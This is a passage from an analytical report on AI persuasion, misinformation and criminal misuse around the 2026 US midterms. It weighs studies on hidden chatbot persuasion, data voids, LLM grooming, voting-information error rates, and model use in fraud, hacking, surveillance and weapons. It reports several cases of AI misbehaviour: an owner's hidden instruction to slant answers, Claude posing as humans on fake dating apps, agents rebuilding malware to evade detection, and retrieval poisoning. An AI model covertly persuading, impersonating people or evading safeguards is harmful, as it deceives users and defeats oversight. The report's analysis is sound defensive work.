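The observed effect was less than a sixth of that. Dividing 0.034 by 0.60 gives an effect of about 0.057 per person exposed. Velez and colleagues estimate 0.068 because they counted as exposed only people who had received an argument for the chatbot's intended side. By either estimate, a few passing mentions were less than a fifth as persuasive as one full conversation.

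Timing somewhat biases the comparison against the hidden instruction. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas some participants had last seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. If only 40 per cent of an effect remains, as in the one-month follow-up with GPT-4o, the expected average falls from 0.216 to about 0.086, which is still two and a half times the observed effect. Participants whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey showed a larger effect, about 0.14 for each person reached, but they were not a random group.

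In a separate paid survey, the two models that ran the platform, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. A more likely explanation than weak models is that the hidden arguments were too brief. A typical conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. More frequent mentions might not have helped much. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions did not change more.

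Velez and colleagues argue that an owner who pushed harder would also risk losing customers. Even with this gentle version, their participants rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But these differences were small, around 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and participants did not detectably use the chatbot less during the experiment. An owner with a dominant product might accept that risk.

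The experiment covered one issue and one kind of interference. A hidden instruction would probably have even less effect on a subject where people have firmer views. But participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more resistant. The researchers also changed only the instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to be more persuasive.

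### What a persuaded voter costs

An outside campaign has to pay to get people's attention, which a chatbot's owner already has. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran survey experiments with about 10,400 people and found that older versions of Claude were roughly as persuasive as campaign ads and other videos. They estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with video ads, although they measured views on policies, not votes.

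For the chatbot, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 on ads and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing costs. They assumed that one conversation in 20 would change someone's mind for at least a month, so each persuaded voter would cost 20 times as much, or $74. The lower figure of $48 came from recruiting people through a paid survey site.

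For video ads, they assumed a price of $50 per thousand views. They also assumed that an ad in real life, where people pay less attention, would have only 1 per cent of the effect it had in the survey. One view in 2,000 would then persuade someone, so persuading one person would cost $100.

The result depends almost entirely on that 1 per cent, the lowest estimate from a panel of 12 experts. Their median estimate was 14 per cent, which would lower the cost of the ads to about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers made no similar reduction for the chatbot. They acknowledge both assumptions, which together mean the figures cannot establish that chatbots are cheaper.

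The experiment is more informative about how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. Even when an ad offered $1 for chatting, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. A more persuasive model would change more minds per conversation but would not make people more likely to click on the ad.

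### Could a persuader secure people's attention?

On one reading of this evidence, surveys greatly overstate the danger because their participants are already paying attention, whereas a real persuader would have to win that attention. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data from late September 2026 showing that about 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included requests for a voting recommendation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that superhuman persuasion in studies has not translated into the real world. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, however, because people who ran a successful AI campaign would have little reason to disclose it, and outsiders would struggle to separate its effect from other influences on the election. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem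 for democracy*, thinks it unlikely that AI will significantly shape election results soon, and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

The other reading is that some persuaders will get the attention that the field experiment lacked, sometimes because users ask them for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude for help with strategic voting in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a council member, Nithya Raman. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, users mostly get political information from Claude, not recommendations, and seek more of it near elections. But if a service handled 100 million conversations a week and only 0.01 per cent were requests for voting advice, there would still be 10,000 such requests. A direct answer to one of them is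 much closer to the open conversation in the field experiment than to a passing mention. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics tend to be engaged and hard to persuade. That is probably true on average, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may well be undecided.

Campaigns can also use chatbots to start conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of candidates in the 2026 US midterms used chatbots to text voters. These bots can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change people's minds. But people can ignore a text as easily as an ad, and NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found the political texting industry divided over whether AI would make texting more effective.

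AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, already have their users' attention for long periods. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* includes addictive companions among the risks of persuasive models. A companion could return to a subject many times and might benefit from its user's trust. In the field experiment, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among those who did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance. An experiment with people who have used a companion for months would be a much better test.

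A chatbot's owner is in the strongest position to influence users, since it controls both the model and the conversations that users start. It could slant answers to political questions without raising the subject. Outside auditors could detect this by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers, as Velez and colleagues suggest. After the Grok episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, IT-Online reports. Published prompts would help outsiders spot another crude edit to them, but would not reveal a slant that the company had trained into the model.

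## Why do chatbots repeat false claims?

A chatbot can also mislead people when nobody intends it to. Sometimes the model invents an answer. Sometimes its training data are out of date, or a web search returns thin or planted material. It may also accept a false assumption in the user's question. These causes need different remedies, but the user sees a similarly fluent and confident answer each time.

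### How a false answer arises

A model writes by choosing likely continuations, so it is most accurate on facts that appear often in its training data. The date of American independence appears in many documents, so the most likely continuation is also true. A small county's ballot drop-off hours may appear in one document or none, but the model can still produce a plausible time because its training data contains thousands of similar sentences. Researchers call this hallucination. Developers train models to answer "I don't know" when they lack the information, but if training simply marks answers right or wrong, a lucky guess scores higher than that answer.

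In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported for The Washington Post on Claude's response to a request for a voter guide for an address in Wyoming. Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and listed a US Senate contest between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova. Both were real candidates, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for state superintendent. Claude seems to have invented the contest using real names, although a muddled web page could have caused the same error.

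Chatbots give outdated answers because a model's weights stop changing when training ends. A model can also miss a rule change from before that date if years of web pages describe the old rule and only a few describe the new one. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. One question was how Arizona voters could fix a ballot signature that officials could not verify. Every model except Google's Gemini gave an old deadline of five business days after the election, in English, Spanish or both. The limit for 2026 was five calendar days, so a voter who trusted the answer could have arrived two days late. The models could search the web, but the researchers suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find.

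When a chatbot searches the web, the model usually sees only passages from the pages that rank well. It can give a false answer if no reliable page exists, a poor page ranks highly, or it treats a weak source as a strong one. ChatGPT put a Georgia address in the wrong congressional district because it relied on myvotega.com, a site with largely AI-generated content. The site's owner told the Post that he was "just a guy with a laptop" and corrected the page.

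Attackers can exploit the same process by planting documents. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on these attacks. Some aim to get a false page retrieved for a particular question, while others supply fabricated reasoning that leads the model to the attacker's conclusion. Models that search can also still invent claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research which found that the listed sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Most of those claims lacked a citation, but a small fraction were fabricated.

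Agreement with the user is easiest to see when a question assumes something false. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" calls for an explanation, and training on human ratings somewhat encourages a model to give one. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, put this question to six chatbots after Russia had shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and all six rejected the premise. De la Fuente and colleagues asked 300 leading questions in English about disputed election claims, and the models affirmed the false claim in only four answers. Agreement therefore seems to be a small problem for single questions about well-known falsehoods. Neither test measured long conversations in which a user keeps insisting, where the results might differ.

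### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former pupil accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of assaulting him in 2012. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, reports that someone had opened the account that posted it in September, using a real man's name and photograph, then waited a month before posting the video. Fifteen automated accounts shared the video at once, and an account with 185,000 followers also shared it. The real man said the person in the video was not him, and the San Antonio police had no report of an assault.

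According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for staged whistleblower videos. The group had spread a similar falsehood about Governor Tim Walz in 2024. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that did not mention it. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September.

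The case illustrates a data void, a question on which so little reliable material exists online that false material can fill the results. Just after a fabricated accusation appears, almost every page that mentions it also repeats it. Reporters need time to find the real man, call the police and examine the video, and a chatbot that searches during those hours may find the accusation but no rebuttal. Traditional search engines have the same weakness, but they show users a list of posts and who wrote them, clues that a summary can leave out. NewsGuard's question was also difficult because someone had accused Talarico. A literal "yes" would have been badly misleading unless the chatbot added that the accuser was fake.

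A lack of information doesn't fully explain this case. Graphika published its findings the day after the video appeared, so information was already becoming available. AI Overview's irrelevant citations also suggest a fault in how it matched claims to sources.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chatbots helped the falsehood reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. That is possible, but NewsGuard tested only the chatbots' answers and did not measure how many people asked. The video had already reached a large audience on X without them. The chatbots may have mattered more to people who had seen the video and wanted to check it. In a Rainey Center poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43 per cent of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check facts.

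### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

Storm-1516 may not have had chatbots in mind, but other Russian operations seem to target them deliberately. In this tactic, known as "LLM grooming", propagandists publish material so that it ends up in models' training data or search results. Lawfare describes the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 sites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI models more than human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had published. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles. In one case reported by UNITED24 Media, four of the ten accepted as genuine a staged Storm-1516 video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump.

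In Harvard's *Misinformation Review* in 2025, Alyukov and colleagues argued instead that Kremlin claims appear in chatbot answers mainly because of data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources. In their view, propagandists benefit from these voids without having manipulated the models.

The two explanations overlap, since planted pages work best where they have little competition. But if the volume of planted text were enough to change what models produce, chatbots should often repeat Russian claims even about major, well-covered events. If voids are the main cause, the failures should cluster around new or obscure claims.

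The evidence mostly favours data voids as the explanation. The chatbots handled the monastery question well. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were common and reliable ones scarce. De la Fuente and colleagues saw the same pattern in American election claims. Models handled widely fact-checked stories of past fraud well, but five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot collection in North Carolina. The researchers found no sign in the citations that anyone had successfully manipulated the models' training data, although citations show only what a search retrieved. NewsGuard's 2025 test can't settle the question because NewsGuard deliberately chose claims that the Pravda network was promoting, many of which may have had little other coverage.

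Voids explain only some of the false claims that chatbots repeat. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them. The models gave misinformation both times, so one good article does not reliably fix the answers. A chatbot may fail to search, or the correction may rank below many copies of the falsehood. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks can greatly improve answers once they enter a model's training data, but they may take months to get there.

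State control of the media can also influence models over the long term. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The study found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. These governments controlled their media long before chatbots existed, so they may not have intended to influence models.

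The Pravda network may well be trying to groom models, but its known successes are easier to explain by a shortage of competing sources than by lasting changes to the models. If that is right, publishing accurate material quickly should prevent many failures. Public bodies are partly responsible for doing this, while developers are responsible for removing any bias their models absorbed in training.

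### How often chatbots get voting information wrong

The largest recent study of voting information covers seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, and 63 closely contested races in the 2026 midterms. The consultancy Dewey Digital ran it for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to resemble what voters type. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics contained outdated or inaccurate information (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). An estimated 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

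Anthropic objected that the researchers had tested Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports this objection and the non-profit's reply that, in its own comparison, Claude gave similar answers on the web and through the interface. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that companies made the same complaint about an earlier test. The objection is a fair reason to be careful about the exact error rate for Claude's own app, but other firms build products on the interface, and their users need correct deadlines too. OpenAI complained that the questions were not representative, but this seems to concern a separate NPR experiment that pressed chatbots to suggest candidates.

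De la Fuente and colleagues found that a similar share of English answers overall, 12 per cent, were outdated or inaccurate, even though they chose the ten states partly for their recent rule changes. Another 16 per cent were essentially correct but left out something a voter might need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61 per cent. The average across all six models was 71 per cent in English but 55 per cent in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out more.

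Schaul and Duncan's voter-guide test is the original study behind widely repeated claims about 3,000 AI voter guides. They asked six chatbots for guides to addresses in every US county. The guides named no congressional district 48 per cent of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22 per cent of the time. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, turned the first figure into "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but leaving out a district is not the same as naming the wrong one. The share of all guides that named a wrong district was about half as large as the 22 per cent suggests:

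*(1 − 0.48) × 0.22 = 0.114, or about 11 per cent*

Error rates in other tests range from zero to more than a third of answers. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots by the company Forum AI. NewsGuard audited 11 AI tools in January 2026.

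| Source | What the chatbots had to answer | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center | Common voter questions, three states | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
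| Schaul and Duncan | Voter guides that named a district | The wrong district | 22% |
| NPR | False stories spread by foreign states | Not clearly debunking the story | About 25% |
| NewsGuard | False claims on controversial news topics | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| Bloomberg Government | Questions about elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested chatbots' answers to questions about the news in an international study. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Twenty per cent contained major inaccuracies, and many of the other problems involved sourcing.

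### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation in failure rates comes from how studies define failure. For the English answers that De la Fuente and colleagues studied, the rate would be 6 per cent counting only plain inaccuracies, 12 per cent with outdated answers included, and 29 per cent with incomplete ones as well. Forum AI's rate rises from nearly 36 per cent to 90 per cent when bias and poor choice of sources also count. States United found no factual errors in early 2026, compared with error rates of 6.9 per cent for Google and 8.2 per cent for ChatGPT a few months earlier. But ChatGPT still gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about races for governor.

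The choice of questions matters just as much. It is much easier to answer when an election takes place than how to fix a rejected signature, and even the same fact can be harder to get right in a different context. In Utah, voters must write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, but election officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. Models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers when asked directly about the rule, but in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting.

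Tests built from current falsehoods produce high rates of false answers partly by design. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, before models have many corrections to cite, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. This method is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. Google made a similar objection to NPR's test, calling its questions rare, and added that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

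Companies also change their products often. Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides after the Post asked about its errors, and during the States United study, Google replaced written summaries with lists of links for many election questions. None of these tests used a random sample of users' real questions, so none gives a general error rate for chatbots.

NPR's test is unusually useful because it compares chatbots with ordinary search. Chatbots left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine may therefore reduce the risk of being misled by foreign propaganda. AI summaries did worse than ordinary results. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most. The test had only 30 questions, all in English, and the result may not extend to voting rules, where the alternative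 to a chatbot is often an official website.

### How many people rely on the answers

About half of American adults use chatbots, but far fewer use them for news or elections. De la Fuente and colleagues put the share who get news from chatbots at about 10 per cent. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that this share had risen since 2025 and that 57 per cent of people who get news this way come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure covers only inaccuracies people notice, or think they notice, and convincing false answers are easy to miss.

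Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8 per cent of adults were using chatbots for this purpose in October 2026. A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, cited by Schaul and Duncan, found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. The surveys probably asked about different things, since "using AI" can include reading a summary above search results and "had used" can cover any past election.

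Even 8 per cent of American adults is roughly 20 million people. If each asked one question about voting logistics and 5.9 per cent of the answers could mislead, more than a million people would receive a potentially harmful answer. Assuming one question each, this estimate is probably too high, because most of these users asked about candidates or issues and some would have checked the answer. The studies did not measure whether anyone lost their vote as a result.

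AI summaries reach many more people than chatbots do, including those who never chose to ask a chatbot. In the US, 77 per cent of adults come across them at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Since the summaries also did worse than chatbots in NPR's test, they may well expose more people to false claims.

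## How much do language models add to fraud, hacking and other crime?

People use language models to deceive, steal and spy. Most of these crimes long predate the models, so the risk a model adds depends on whether it removes what used to hold criminals back. A scammer mostly needs conversation, which models supply cheaply, while someone building a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practice.

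### Fraud

Scammers have to find people, sound plausible and keep them talking. A model can fix a scammer's grammar, translate messages and adapt them to what the victim has said about work, family or hobbies.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes how criminal gangs in Southeast Asia use models for romance scams, in which an operator befriends a victim over several weeks, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding victims and winning their trust, largely by text and from scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily. They used it to polish drafts, translate, and write replies based on a victim's earlier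 messages.

None of the insiders described a gang that had automated the whole process. They said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Gangs also reserved the final stage, when victims hand over large sums, for their most experienced staff.

Gressel and colleagues then compared AI and human operators. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that it involved texting two people every day for a week. One of the two was a software agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that imitated human texting habits. Both partners offered friendship and emotional support, following a plan based on real scammers' playbooks. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46 per cent did so for the AI, compared with 18 per cent for the human.

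With 22 people, that is roughly ten people against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have found one more useful. The human partners had only six hours of training, and an experienced scammer might well have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Still, the volunteers reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. A 2025 model could apparently build trust at least as well as a briefly trained person.

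A network of fake dating apps has since used AI personas on a much larger scale. Anthropic found that a studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and used it to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 users. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per user. Users who ran out of messages and matches had to buy more. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, who handled the video calls that Claude could not. The published account gives no figure for what users lost.

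These apps largely avoided the cost problem that the insiders described, because they charged for the conversation itself, whereas weeks of conversation in a romance scam may earn nothing. Cheaper models could remove the problem for romance scams too. But if gangs automated the early stages, the few senior staff who take the money could become the bottleneck, so losses would probably grow less than the number of conversations.

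### How much of the money lost to fraud involves AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. The table combines figures from SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

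| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | Total | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| All losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This may reflect the type of scam more than any advantage from AI. Investment scams, which tend to be expensive, accounted for 71 per cent of AI-related losses but only 41 per cent of all losses. IC3 lists romance scams separately, at $929 million, but the scams that Gressel and colleagues studied could fit either category because they begin as a romance and end as an investment.

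The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low. Victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote a message, though they can recognise a badly faked video. But the category covers much more than language models, including cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos of relatives or public figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Some of these scams would have succeeded without AI. The $893 million therefore probably underestimates losses in which AI played some part, but it could be well above or below the losses that language models caused.

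### Hacking

Hackers mostly use models to write software. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine per cent of the users had asked Claude for help developing tools, mostly malicious software, and 65 per cent had used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 users, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered.

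Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The score measures how concerning the misuse is and does not predict whether an attack will work, so the rise is not evidence that more attacks succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts they had enough detail on, so the percentages may not hold for all malicious users.

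The hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are more serious than most of these. A group with links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware if they had. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A group in China that included two undergraduates ran an automated search for unknown security flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

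One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and the companies that supply their software. The activist gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets, then built a website where anyone could search by name for people associated with a political movement. Like several of the criminals, the activist used stolen access to Claude that somebody else was paying for.

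### Has AI closed the skill gap?

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes a less dramatic change. It found that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, and that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of it.

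These accounts are mostly compatible. Anthropic also calls the attacks familiar and found none that depended on an entirely new technique. A familiar attack can still do much more damage if more people can carry it out or if one person can run it against dozens of companies at once. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

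The NCSC and Anthropic disagree mainly about skill. The NCSC thinks the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, whereas Anthropic thinks one person can now run campaigns that recently required many specialists. Anthropic's cases are better evidence that AI saves labour than that it replaces skill. The Russian group appears to have been professional spies, and one of the Chinese students had interned at a security company. They probably already knew what to ask for, and AI let them get more done. The French-speaking activist is a stronger example of AI replacing skill, though it is hard to tell how skilled this person already was.

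Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk score, as one would expect if models let unskilled people do serious harm. But unskilled users who achieved little were less likely to be investigated, and leaving them out would make the correlation look weaker than it is. An uplift study with hackers of different abilities would be a more direct test, but neither of Anthropic's publications includes one.

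The NCSC's reassurance about novelty may not last long. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would improve existing methods up to 2027, and that only highly capable states would be able to exploit its full potential in the near term. In September 2026, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later dated the start of that rise to the same month.

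Then, on 1 December, the agency reported "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. This was a test rather than a real attack, and criminals may not have access to models this strong. However, all the hacking in Anthropic's report involved models less capable than the company's best, so those cases may understate what attackers could do with a stronger one.

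### State surveillance

Anthropic's cases suggest that language models can now do much of the work of state surveillance, including writing the software, reading posts and compiling files. Security services could collect data on their citizens long before these models existed, but they needed people for those tasks. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national interception platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The platform could produce a file on any phone number without a warrant.

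An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A user in China compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures, work that would normally take a team of analysts. Another user, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to approach people in Syria in the local dialect and try to recruit them as informants on Uyghur fighters.

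Anthropic has good evidence that state-linked users built these tools and wrote these files, because they did so in its own product, but it has much less evidence of what happened next. Its account does not establish that anyone went to prison because of a file Claude wrote. The figure of 6,388 people profiled in a year comes from the Iranian organisation that claims to have profiled them. A separate commercial platform for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf was still in a pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that its operators had used the platform's later stages against real targets.

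The platform could still cause harm. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, and those services could immediately use a faster way of choosing targets. Banning the consultant did not disable the platform, because it runs on local computers with other models.

### Conventional weapons

Anthropic describes four groups that used Claude to develop weapons software. The groups already had expertise and access to hardware, so the model mainly saved them engineering time. A cell in northern Yemen got the furthest. It used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, as the users returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon.

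Freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A researcher in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on radar and air defences, then changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. These cases show that people developing weapons find Claude useful for writing software, but how much sooner any of them might have a working weapon as a result is still a matter of judgement.

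### Biological weapons

Biological misuse is harder to recognise, because research that could make a disease more dangerous often resembles research on preventing it. The five cases Anthropic published involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

One researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a stronger model to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox and explicitly focused on weakening a virus.

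Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that state-linked researchers, some with projects that could serve either medicine or weapons, routinely evade its controls to use Claude. It does not conclude that a biological attack is imminent. Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but says it can no longer be sure of this for current models.

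Besides the concern about scientists at established institutions, a model might help a novice acquire skills that used to take years of training. Researchers have begun to test this with controlled studies. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they were either short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of how language models affect novices' performance in this kind of biology. Participants worked in a physical laboratory, where success depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words.

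*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work people can do at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, attempted longer coding tasks, usually one each.

A model that greatly improves a novice's answers to virology questions may help far less with delicate laboratory work. The laboratory trial tested assistance from mid-2025 models, and a null result would not rule out uplift from the much stronger models of late 2026. Both studies also cover far less than a full attack, which would require someone to obtain materials, produce and spread the agent, and avoid being caught.

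### How often, and how bad?

Ranking these crimes by how often they happen now gives a very different order from ranking them by how much harm a single success could do.

| Misuse | Evidence that it happens now | What one success could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 22,364 AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Take a victim's savings |
| Hacking | 832 banned accounts in one study, and a marked rise in attacks since September 2026 | Expose thousands of organisations or disrupt essential services |
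| State surveillance | A small number of published cases, some covering many people | Help a government persecute its opponents nationwide |
| Conventional weapons | Four published software projects, with no confirmed working weapon | Kill many people in one attack |
| Biological weapons | Five published cases of research with possible military uses, but no attack | Start a pandemic that kills millions |

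Fraud is clearly the most common of these crimes and biological attack potentially the worst, but the middle of the severity ranking is debatable. Hacking could move up if attackers shut down a hospital system or a power grid. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

The two rankings differ largely because a model can do most of a scammer's work but only part of a weapon builder's. Fraud needs little beyond conversation and a way to collect money. It pays quickly, and a scammer who fails with one person can try another the same day. Few people want a biological weapon, and building one requires specialised skills, materials and facilities. The obstacles that a model doesn't remove keep the worst harms rare.

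Biological attacks can be an important risk even if they are rare. The real probabilities are unknown, but suppose the chance of an attack that kills a million people is one in 1,000 each year. The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths a year, although about 99 decades in 100 would pass without an attack. If a new model doubled that chance, the expected toll would rise to 2,000 deaths a year, but nobody could detect the change by counting attacks, because they would still be 500 years apart on average. A developer can learn from thousands of fraud complaints and adjust its precautions every few months, but it has to decide on precautions against biological weapons before there are any attacks to learn from, using laboratory trials and tests of what its models can do.

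## What happens to institutions when text costs almost nothing to produce?

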